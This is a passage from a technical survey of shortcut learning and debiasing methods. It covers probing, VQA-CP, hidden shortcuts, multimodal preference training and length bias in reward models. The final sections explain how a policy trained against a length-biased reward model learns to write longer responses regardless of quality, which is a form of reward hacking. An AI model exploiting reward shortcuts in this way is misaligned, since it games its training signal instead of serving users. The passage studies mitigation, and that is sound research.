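The threshold prevents both failures. The method discards "NetMessage" because its probability is far below a tenth of the highest. When the large model gives one token a probability above about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the subtraction has no effect. This protects "orn" and most choices that grammar determines. When the large model is less certain, several tokens remain, and the subtraction determines which one is chosen. In the passage about Hawaii, it ranked the correct "1961" above a repeat of "Hawaii", even though "1961" had a probability of only 0.1.

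Li and colleagues tested the method on news, Wikipedia and stories, using large models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. For coherence, human judges preferred the method's text 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the most likely tokens. Its vocabulary was sometimes less varied.

The small model has to fail in the same way as the large one. Li and colleagues recommend using the smallest model of the same family. They found that very simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, made too many unrelated errors to be useful. They also restricted how much of the text the small model could see, much as a designer withholds the premise from a hypothesis-only classifier. Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025) argue in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* that a single small model captures only some of the large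 model's failures. They combine several small models, adapt the threshold to the whole group, and report more fluent and coherent text than with the original method.

The threshold would be harder to use in training against a shortcut. It relies on the large model being confident about grammar and unsure where the small model goes wrong. A classifier trained on flawed data can be as confident about a shortcut as about a rule of grammar, and then a threshold on its confidence would protect both.

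## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

A representation can still contain a shortcut that no longer affects the model's answers, and a model can stop using one shortcut but start using another. Researchers therefore run two separate tests, which often give conflicting results. The first checks whether a new classifier can still recover the shortcut from the trained encoder, and the second checks whether the model's answers improve on data where the shortcut is misleading.

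### Probing a frozen encoder

The usual test of a representation has three steps:

1. Finish training the main model and freeze its encoder.
2. Encode a set of examples and label each one with the information to look for.
3. Train a new classifier, called a *probe*, on the encodings and measure its accuracy on held-out examples.

Some probes predict the task label from a partial input, such as the encoding of the hypothesis alone. Others predict the shortcut, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation.

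A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov and colleagues recovered nearly all of the give-away information from hypothesis encoders trained against an adversary, but they also probed an untrained encoder with random weights. That probe predicted the label from the hypothesis with 63.26% accuracy, compared with 34.28% for always guessing the most common label. The word vectors that enter the encoder already carry information about the give-away words, and a random network preserves much of it. Adversarial training had left these word vectors fixed, which may be why a new probe could recover so much. Belinkov and colleagues suggest applying the adversary to the word vectors as well.

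Raising the weights in their random-premise method lowered the probe's score below its score on the random encoder. Accuracy on the inference task also fell, so the encoder had probably lost useful information along with the shortcut.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran the same kind of test on Twitter messages. Their recurrent network predicted either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the encoding. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on the author's location and dialect.) Every label was balanced, so guessing scores 50%. During training the adversary's accuracy stayed close to that level, as if the encoder had removed the attribute completely. A new classifier with the same architecture then did better:

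| Main task | Attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute (%) | Probe, ordinary encoder (%) | Probe, after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Training against the adversary removed more than half of the recoverable information about race from the sentiment model, measured by how far the probe's accuracy exceeded 50%, but only about a sixth of the information about gender. The adversary's own score was near chance in both cases, so it is almost useless for judging how much information remains. On 166,000 messages not used in the adversarial training, the probe's accuracy for race in the sentiment model was even higher, at 59.7%.

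Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. Restarting the adversary at intervals, or letting it train for a while before its gradient reached the encoder, did not help further.

These attributes had no link to the label in the balanced data, so they were not shortcuts. To create a link, Elazar and Goldberg drew 80% of the messages in one class from one group and 80% of those in the other class from the other group. Without an adversary, the probe's accuracy for race in the sentiment model rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. They kept the probe's own data balanced, which is essential in any test of this kind. If the attribute still predicted the label there, a probe could score well by detecting the sentiment and predicting the author's race from it.

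### Debiasing can make the shortcut easier to read

Methods that correct only the predictions do not train the encoder to discard any information. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested how such methods affect BERT's encodings. They trained linear probes to detect three properties of a sentence pair: a negative word in the hypothesis, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, and a hypothesis that is a subsequence of the premise. Each probing dataset had equal numbers of examples with and without the property.

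Accuracy is a crude measure here, because a probe with enough data may learn to extract a property that the encoding hardly reveals. They therefore also measured how few bits it takes to transmit the probe's labels to someone who already has the encodings. The sender divides the examples into $S$ portions and sends the $n_1$ labels of the first portion without compression. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the portions sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next portion. With $K$ possible labels, the total length is

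$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\big(\text{labels of portion } i+1\mid\text{encodings}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ portions. A probe that learns the property from few examples gives a short code. The reported score is the *compression*,

$$C=\frac{|D|\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of examples. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, a compression of 3.2 means about 313 bits and a compression of 4.9 about 204.

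The table shows results for models trained on MultiNLI. The HANS columns show accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. TinyBERT, the deficient model in the last two rows, is a much smaller version of BERT.

| Training | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
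| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, hand-made features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, hand-made features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularisation, few examples | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT, end to end | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

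All eight debiased models in this experiment, including three that the table leaves out, had higher compression than the ordinary one. They answered better when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, but the shortcut was easier to read from their encodings. The increase was specific to the shortcut. On nine tests of general linguistic information, such as a verb's tense or a subject's number, the debiased models scored about the same on average as the ordinary one.

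Mendelson and Belinkov also claim that the more successful a method is, the more accessible the shortcut becomes, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlation between compression and improvement on shifted data was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in the other (−0.26). But each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

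Some results on SNLI were also exceptions to the main finding. Confidence regularisation lowered the compression for word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 while raising accuracy on HANS from 48.4% to 62.0%, and one version of the focal loss had similar effects. For negative words in MultiNLI, compression rose even in models that did no better on the hard test examples.

A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a property from an encoding, which is different from how much information about the property the encoding contains. Training may have rearranged existing information so that it is easier to extract. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the paper's title, which claims that the shortcut becomes more *accessible*, than to its abstract, which claims that the model encodes more of it.

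### Why correcting the answers can have this effect

The lack of pressure on the encoder explains why a shortcut can survive debiasing, but not why it becomes easier to read. A likely reason is that several of the training losses reward the main model for detecting the shortcut.

Under confidence regularisation, the main model has to recognise the examples that the shortcut solves, because it is trained to match targets that are flattest where the deficient model is confident and correct.

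The debiased focal loss has a similar effect when its exponent $\gamma$ is above 1, since it can then reward the main model for learning the reverse of the shortcut. Suppose that there are two equally common labels and that the shortcut is independent of the rest of the input, $x_R$, once the label is known. Let $b$ be the deficient model's probability for the first label. The true probability of each label is then proportional to $P(y\mid x_R)\,b_y$, and the loss weights it by $(1-b_y)^\gamma$. The main model minimises the loss by giving the two labels the odds

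$$\frac{q_1}{q_2}=\frac{P(1\mid x_R)}{P(2\mid x_R)}\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\right)^{\gamma-1}.$$

If $b=0.9$, the best answer multiplies the odds of the shortcut's label by $1/9$ with $\gamma=2$ and by $1/729$ with $\gamma=4$. A model must encode a shortcut to reverse it. This fits another of Mendelson and Belinkov's results, that word overlap and subsequences both became easier to extract when they raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4.

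Under the same assumption, a product of experts creates no such incentive. But word overlap is more reliable in some sentence pairs than in others, and the main model has to counteract the deficient model wherever it is overconfident. Word overlap is also partly a legitimate feature. A model that handles "the doctor paid the actor" correctly may first detect that the words match and then check who paid whom.

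### When an encoded shortcut affects the answers

A successful probe means the method has failed if the goal is to stop anyone from inferring an author's race from an encoding, but it may be harmless if the goal is correct answers. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that making a shortcut easier to extract isn't necessarily bad, and He and colleagues kept negation in the representation on purpose.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to distinguish harmless from harmful encodings. One linear probe predicts the task label and another predicts the shortcut, with weight vectors $w_c$ and $w_s$. The measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

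$$\text{CDRE}=\frac{|w_c\cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}.$$

If the two directions are orthogonal, moving the encoding along the shortcut's direction does not change the task probe's score. If they point the same way, the same move also changes the predicted label.

Singh fine-tuned two language models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one experiment, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, a prefix with a speaker number indicated the label. A third experiment used word overlap in MultiNLI as the shortcut. When 99% of the training examples contained the capitalisation shortcut, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. The prefix reduced Gemma's accuracy less, to 84.2%. The probes could detect both shortcuts, but the final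 cosine was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma with capitals, and below 0.01 for both models with the prefix.

Llama's results contradict Singh's conclusion that a shortcut does harm only when its direction aligns with the task's. With the prefix shortcut, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower on text without the prefix than on text with it, even though the cosine between the two directions was near zero. The gap was only 15 points with the word-overlap shortcut, whose cosine was clearly higher.

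Penalizing the alignment raised accuracy for capitals and word overlap in both models but made no real difference for the prefix. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence across two models and two tasks. Each result comes from a single training run, and the film-review probes had only 100 examples. The distinction between encoding a shortcut and using it is sound, but this measure of it needs independent testing.

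### How models exploited VQA-CP

Accuracy on shifted data can mislead too, although it seems the more direct test. On VQA-CP, for example, a model can gain points just by avoiding answers that were common in training. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most published methods for the dataset relied on knowing how it had been constructed. As a control, they tested extremely simple methods, including one that produced answers at random, and these outscored the best published systems on some question types.

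They also objected that researchers commonly chose their settings on the test set and measured ordinary accuracy only after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly distributed. Retraining can hide a loss of accuracy, because it does not show how the model trained on VQA-CP performs on data like its own training set. Grand and Belinkov held out such data and found that their adversary caused large drops in in-domain accuracy.

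*A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined methods that train a model to attend to the image regions people consider relevant. These methods had raised scores on VQA-CP, supposedly because the model made better use of the image. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human cues with random or irrelevant ones, scores improved about as much. They attributed the gains to regularisation, which kept the models from overfitting to common answers. A simple regulariser that used no human cues came close to the best results on VQA-CP v2.

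Those methods have no deficient model, but the same control works for methods that do. ItRequires replacing the deficient model with something uninformative and measuring how much of the gain remains. Utama and colleagues ran this control for confidence regularisation by training on unflattened answers, which accounted for part of the gain on HANS.

Tuning on the shifted test set inflates results even if a method doesn't exploit the way the set was built. If ten settings are equally good and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, as Utama and colleagues found for the product of experts on HANS, the best of the ten would score about 4 points above the average by luck. The variation can be much larger, as in Mendelson and Belinkov's five runs of ordinary training, where accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs averaged 38.9% with a standard deviation of 18.8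 points. To limit the tuning problem, they used settings from earlier work or chose new ones by accuracy on ordinary validation data.

### Switching to another shortcut

A shifted test set normally breaks one known shortcut. A model that has switched to another shortcut will still score better if that shortcut works in the test data. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested for this switch in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, using datasets in which they controlled every shortcut.

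Ravichander and colleagues used six tasks, three with sequences of numbers and three with sentences, and each task contained two shortcuts. The *targeted* shortcut was a particular word or number that indicated the label, and the deficient model used it to predict the label. The *hidden* shortcut was a match between the two inputs, such as the same last number in both sequences, and the deficient model did not use it. They then measured how often BERT's answers agreed with each shortcut. Both shortcuts were independent of the correct answer in this test, so 50% agreement means that a shortcut had no influence.

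The table shows agreement with the hidden shortcut under each kind of training. The last two columns give accuracy on test data with neither shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary (%) | Reweighting (%) | Product of experts (%) | Confidence regularisation (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, product of experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
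| Compare sums | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Divisibility of a sum | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Synonym or antonym | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Pronouns needing common sense | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

Reweighting and the product of experts both reduced agreement with the targeted shortcut from 85–99% under ordinary training to 47–50%, a good result by the usual standard. But both also increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in every task. In the two tasks that BERT could not learn at all, divisibility and pronouns, its answers followed the hidden shortcut almost perfectly. A test set in which only the targeted shortcut failed would not have revealed this.

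Reliance on the hidden shortcut increased consistently with only two of the three methods, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. The third method, confidence regularisation, lowered that reliance in three tasks. It also removed the targeted shortcut less completely, leaving 68% agreement in the pronoun task.

The researchers then removed the hidden shortcut from the data, leaving only the targeted one. Accuracy on data without shortcuts rose clearly only in the task of comparing the first numbers, from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting and to 95.2% with the product of experts. It stayed near 50% in the divisibility and pronoun tasks. Penalizing a shortcut can't teach a model a task it is unable to learn, so debiasing helps mainly when the model can learn the task but the shortcut is easier.

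In the synonym task, the product of experts and reweighting worked better with more training examples. Discarding the examples that fit the shortcut worked worst when such examples were common. When Ravichander and colleagues added more wrong labels, models trained ordinarily or with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted shortcut, while models trained with the other methods relied more on the hidden one.

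These results all come from artificial data with exactly two shortcuts and perfectly labelled examples, except where noise was added. Real datasets have more shortcuts, often weaker ones, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The pattern also appeared with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT.

### Deficient models as baselines in 2025

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared older methods with their own, called InterpoLL. It uses a deficient model only to sort the training data. Examples that a small BERT gets right count as majority examples and the rest as minority examples. For a majority example $x_i$, training picks a minority example $x_j$ with the same label and mixes their representations,

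$$z_i=(1-\lambda)f(x_i)+\lambda f(x_j),$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The mixture weakens the shortcut in the representation while the correct label stays the same.

The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI and HANS, and average and minority-group accuracy on two datasets of abusive language, CivilComments and FDCL18. Mixup is a general-purpose method that blends random pairs of examples and doesn't use a deficient model.

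| Training | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) | CivilComments, average (%) | CivilComments, minority (%) | FDCL18, average (%) | FDCL18, minority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 85.2 | 63.5 | 81.3 | 35.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 83.8 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 53.1 |
| Product of experts, small model | 83.8 | 71.8 | 83.1 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 56.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 71.9 | 84.2 | 67.2 | 76.3 | 55.9 |
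| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 55.6 |
| Mixup | 84.7 | 69.3 | 84.9 | 66.9 | – | – |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

The older methods all improve accuracy on minority examples, but sometimes greatly reduce average accuracy. On FDCL18, the product of experts gains 17.5 points for the minority group but loses 11.8 on average. Mixup nearly matches the product of experts on HANS without using any information about the shortcut. This parallels the result with random cues in visual question answering, and suggests that general regularisation could account for a large part of such gains.

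On separate stress tests for inference, fact-checking and question pairs, the product of experts averaged 63.1%, the same as ordinary training. The other deficient-model methods tested gained at most 1.1 points over ordinary training, while InterpoLL averaged 68.9%. The older methods seem to help mostly with the kind of shift they were designed for.

InterpoLL's success is weak evidence about whether a *deficient* model helps. Accuracy on HANS was 74.8% when Korakakis and colleagues sorted the data with BERT-large, which is bigger than the main model, and 75.3% when they used the main model's own early mistakes.

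They also repeated the probing test. The compression for word overlap was 2.9 after ordinary training, 3.9 with the product of experts and 4.5 with confidence regularisation, which supports Mendelson and Belinkov's finding. InterpoLL had the lowest compression, 2.7, but its difference from ordinary training is within the variation between runs. The figures for the product of experts need checking because they are identical to those for Just Train Twice on all three shortcuts, including the standard deviations.

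Zhao and colleagues compared their method MiMu, which targets several shortcuts at once, with three methods based on deficient models. MiMu calibrates one model's confidence, then trains a second model to follow the first one's attention while random parts of the input are masked. The baseline scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may affect the comparison. Accuracy on PAWS, the shifted test for question pairs, is split by the correct answer:

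| Training | MultiNLI, mismatched (%) | HANS (%) | PAWS, same meaning (%) | PAWS, different (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4 | 61.5 | 85.2 | 23.2 |
| Reweighting | 81.2 | 69.2 | 89.2 | 50.6 |
| Product of experts | 81.0 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 82.7 | 69.1 | 91.0 | 19.8 |
| MiMu | 83.8 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 54.6 |

MiMu has the best scores on HANS and on PAWS pairs with different meanings. But it loses 15 points on PAWS pairs with the same meaning, so part of its gain comes from answering "different" more often overall. Simple reweighting averages 69.9% across the two kinds of pair, compared with 62.2% for MiMu.

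Zhao and colleagues added a different watermark to each class of images in ImageNet-9 and trained a large vision transformer on them. On test images with a random background, a random watermark or both, ordinary training scored 77.1%, 73.6% and 74.2%. Learning from Failure scored almost the same, at 77.1%, 73.6% and 74.1%. It needs training examples that contradict the shortcut, and there are none for the watermark if every training image carries the watermark of its class. MiMu doesn't need such examples, and it scored 80.2%, 80.4% and 78.7%.

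## Deficient references in training language, vision-language and reward models

The methods described so far mostly train classifiers and other models with a fixed set of answers, but models that write free text take shortcuts too. A chatbot can give a reply that would fit any message, and a vision-language model can answer from the question without using the image. A reward model, which scores responses to train another model, can favour long ones. The remedies still compare the main model with a deficient reference, but the reference is often something other than a separate network, such as the main model with part of its input hidden or the length of a response.

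### Generic replies in dialogue

Dialogue models tend to give safe, empty replies such as "I don't know". Early remedies penalised the most frequent replies. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* that this misses replies that are rare but equally empty, and encourages replies that are rare because they make no sense.

One method trains a "negative teacher" that produces a generic reply to each message. The teacher receives the full message, and only its replies are deficient. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to imitate its teacher, but here the student is trained to differ from the teacher as much as possible at several levels of the network. Contrastive decoding also favours text to which a weaker model assigns low probability, but it does so during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

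Li, Feng and colleagues report better results than earlier negative training methods. These results are evidence that the replies improved, but they don't directly measure how much the student still relies on generic ones. Distance from the teacher would be a poor measure of this, because a student could also move away from generic but grammatical replies by writing nonsense.

### Preference training that ignores the image

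Vision-language models often learn from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected by a judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model. For an image $m$, a question $q$ and a response $y$, it defines an implicit reward

$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w)-r(m,q,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

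In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on 10,000 such pairs with all the images removed. On MMHalBench, a test of whether models invent things about images, the resulting model did as well as or slightly better than one trained with the images. With DPO, the models had apparently learned which responses sound better, whatever the image showed.

Their remedy adds a second comparison, in which the question and the response stay the same and only the image changes:

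$$\mathcal L_{\text{cond}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w)-r(\tilde m,q,y_w)\big),$$

where $\tilde m$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original image. A model that ignores the image gives both sides the same reward, so its loss stays at $\log 2\approx0.69$. The deficient reference is therefore the model itself with most of the image missing, and the loss penalises it for finding the chosen response equally suitable in both cases.

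A third term, $-\log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w)\big)$, rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely than it was before training. Without it, DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less likely.

The next table shows results for two models. Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that the model mentions.

| Training | MMHalBench score (0–6) | MMHalBench, responses with inventions (%) | Object HalBench, responses with inventions (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
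|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, before | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA 7B, before | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA 7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA 7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

Bunny's coverage was almost seven points lower than with DPO, so it may invent less partly because it mentions less. The scores by question type are better evidence that it uses the image. About half of Bunny's gain over DPO on MMHalBench came from questions with a false premise about the image, which a model can't recognise from the question alone. Its score on those questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17.

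Removing either addition lowered Bunny's score, to 2.50 without the third term and 2.36 without the image comparison. When $\tilde m$ was an unrelated image, 40.7% of Object HalBench responses contained inventions, compared with 27.0% when it was a crop, probably because unrelated images are too easy to detect. Crops may have a milder version of this weakness, since a model could learn to recognise them instead of checking whether the image supports the response.

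### Rewarding the difference that the image makes

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar comparison to reinforcement learning in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They started from GRPO, a standard method in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. Of 200 errors they examined from a model trained this way, 67% came from misreading the image, such as attaching a length to the wrong side of a triangle. GRPO rewards the final answer and has no term specifically encouraging the model to look at the image.

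Their method, PAPO, runs the model a second time on each solution with 60% of the image's patches masked at random. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal J=\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mask}}\big)-\eta_1H(\pi)-\eta_2H(\pi_{\text{mask}}),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ are the model's predictions with the full and the masked image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is large when a solution is much more likely with the full image than with the masked one. The last two terms penalise the entropy $H$ of each set of predictions, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are weights.

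The table gives average accuracy (%) over eight benchmarks and over the tests that depend most on the image. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Model and baseline | All, baseline | All, PAPO | Image-dependent, baseline | Image-dependent, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
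| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

Wang, Guo and colleagues report overall gains of 4.4–17.5%, but these are relative. In percentage points, PAPO gained 2.0 to 8.2. The largest gain was over a baseline that had collapsed late in training. For the 7B model with GRPO, about three quarters of the gain on image-dependent tests came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

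The most direct evidence is a second manual review of errors, in which misreadings of the image fell by 30.5%. PAPO also did as well as the baseline or better on text-only questions with pictures of random noise attached, a test of whether the model now used images indiscriminately.

### When the difference grows too large

The weight $\gamma$ has a narrow useful range. For the 3B model with GRPO, average accuracy rose from 47.9% without the new term to 48.6% at $\gamma=0.005$ and 49.9% at $\gamma=0.02$, then fell to 34.4% at $\gamma=0.04$. The entropy terms did not prevent this collapse. The 7B model collapsed at $\gamma=0.02$ unless training included additional regularisation. Collapsed models wrote unrelated words in the middle of their reasoning. Masking the whole image caused earlier collapse.

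A decomposition in *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) helps to explain this behaviour. Let $o$ be the model's output, $I$ the full image and $\tilde I$ the masked one. Let $\bar p$ be the prediction that the model *should* make from the masked image, which is the average of its full-image predictions over all images that look the same once masked. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mask}}\big)=I(o;I\mid q,\tilde I)+\mathbb E\,\text{KL}\big(\bar p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mask}}\big).$$

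The first term is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the hidden part of the image. The second measures how badly the model predicts the answer without that part.

Suppose half the buses in the data are red and half are blue, and the model always names the right colour when the bus is visible. When the bus is masked, a sensible model gives each colour a probability of 50%. The divergence is then 1 bit, all from the first term. If the model instead gives each colour 1% and puts the other 98% on nonsense, the divergence rises to 6.6 bits, although its use of the image has not changed.

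The 2026 paper argues that training will not exploit the second term because the same network makes both predictions, so worsening its guesses would also damage its answers with the full image. PAPO's collapse suggests that this damage does not reliably prevent the problem. If the weight is large enough, training can favour the divergence even as accuracy falls. The entropy terms help at moderate weights because they discourage the model from spreading probability over many unrelated words. In the 7B model, penalising both entropies raised average accuracy to 61.7%, compared with 61.1% for penalising only the full-image entropy. Penalising only the masked entropy delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

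PAPO also rewards the difference on every word, including words that grammar determines and that should not depend on the image. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* masks one type of input, such as the video or the sound, and compares predictions only on the words that report evidence from that input.

### Length as a shortcut in reward models

A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It usually learns from pairs of responses that people have compared, with the loss

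$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A language model then trains to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model has learned that longer is better, the language model learns to write more, whether or not the extra text helps. Length is a hard shortcut to remove because detail can make a response better. In the test data of one study below, people preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs. A reward model that chose the longer response half the time could therefore agree with them on at most 84% of pairs.

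**A biased expert.** Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together as a product of experts. The main one had 7 billion parameters. The deficient one had 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its word vectors, which was meant to obscure the meaning of the text and leave its length visible. For a pair of responses, multiplying the two models' probabilities is the same as adding their reward gaps:

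$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\big(\Delta r_{\text{main}}+\Delta r_{\text{def}}\big).$$

The description here uses the standard form of the method, because the formula printed in the paper takes logarithms of the rewards, which can be negative. If the deficient model scores a long chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the chosen response already has a 0.88 predicted probability of being preferred before the main model's scores are added. Training then does little to make the main model favour length. Only the main model provides rewards during reinforcement learning.

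The table shows the rank correlation between reward and length and the average length of responses after reinforcement learning, for three base models of 2022–2023:

| Base model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, two experts | Length before RL | Length, ordinary reward | Length, two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 468 | 503 | 485 |
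| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 513 | 689 | 586 |

These measure the shortcut directly and show that the method weakened it but did not remove it, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Human judges gave the Alpaca model trained this way a win rate of 57% against the one trained with the ordinary reward, counting ties as half a win.

It is less clear that the deficient model learned *only* length. When Alpaca trained on the deficient model's rewards alone, its responses grew to an average length of 684, so the deficient model clearly rewards length. But its accuracy rose from 56.4% with 560 million parameters to 66.7% with 7.1 billion. A small model can detect length as easily as a large one, so the larger versions must have learned something about content too. Training the main model against such a version would also discourage it from learning that content.

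**A head for length.** Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a single reward model two final layers, or heads, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). The sum of the two has to predict which response people prefer. An additional loss separates them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,L)\big|-\rho(r_L,L),$$

where $L$ is the length of a response and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch. A further term makes the two heads' weight vectors orthogonal. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head. The length head can read everything in the shared representation, so what makes it a deficient reference is the reward for tracking length.

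The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. For responses of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 gave higher scores to language models trained with the quality head than to models trained with the ordinary reward at the same response length. Eight students also preferred the quality-head models' responses when they compared responses of similar length.

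But a correlation near zero does not mean that the reward model had stopped favouring length. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one:

| Reward model | Longer response preferred (%) | Shorter response preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| Quality head | 82.4 | 45.4 |

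The quality head is still wrong in most pairs where the shorter response is better. These figures and the 66% share imply that it chooses the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. A likely reason is that the loss measures correlation across responses to *different* prompts, so a reward can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

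### Penalising information about known biases

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called DIR in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. DIR describes each pair of responses with an attribute $b$, such as their difference in length, and penalises the mutual information between $b$ and the reward model's last hidden states $H$ for the two responses. Mutual information also covers non-linear relationships, which a Pearson correlation can miss. For example, a reward that peaks at medium length could have zero correlation with length.

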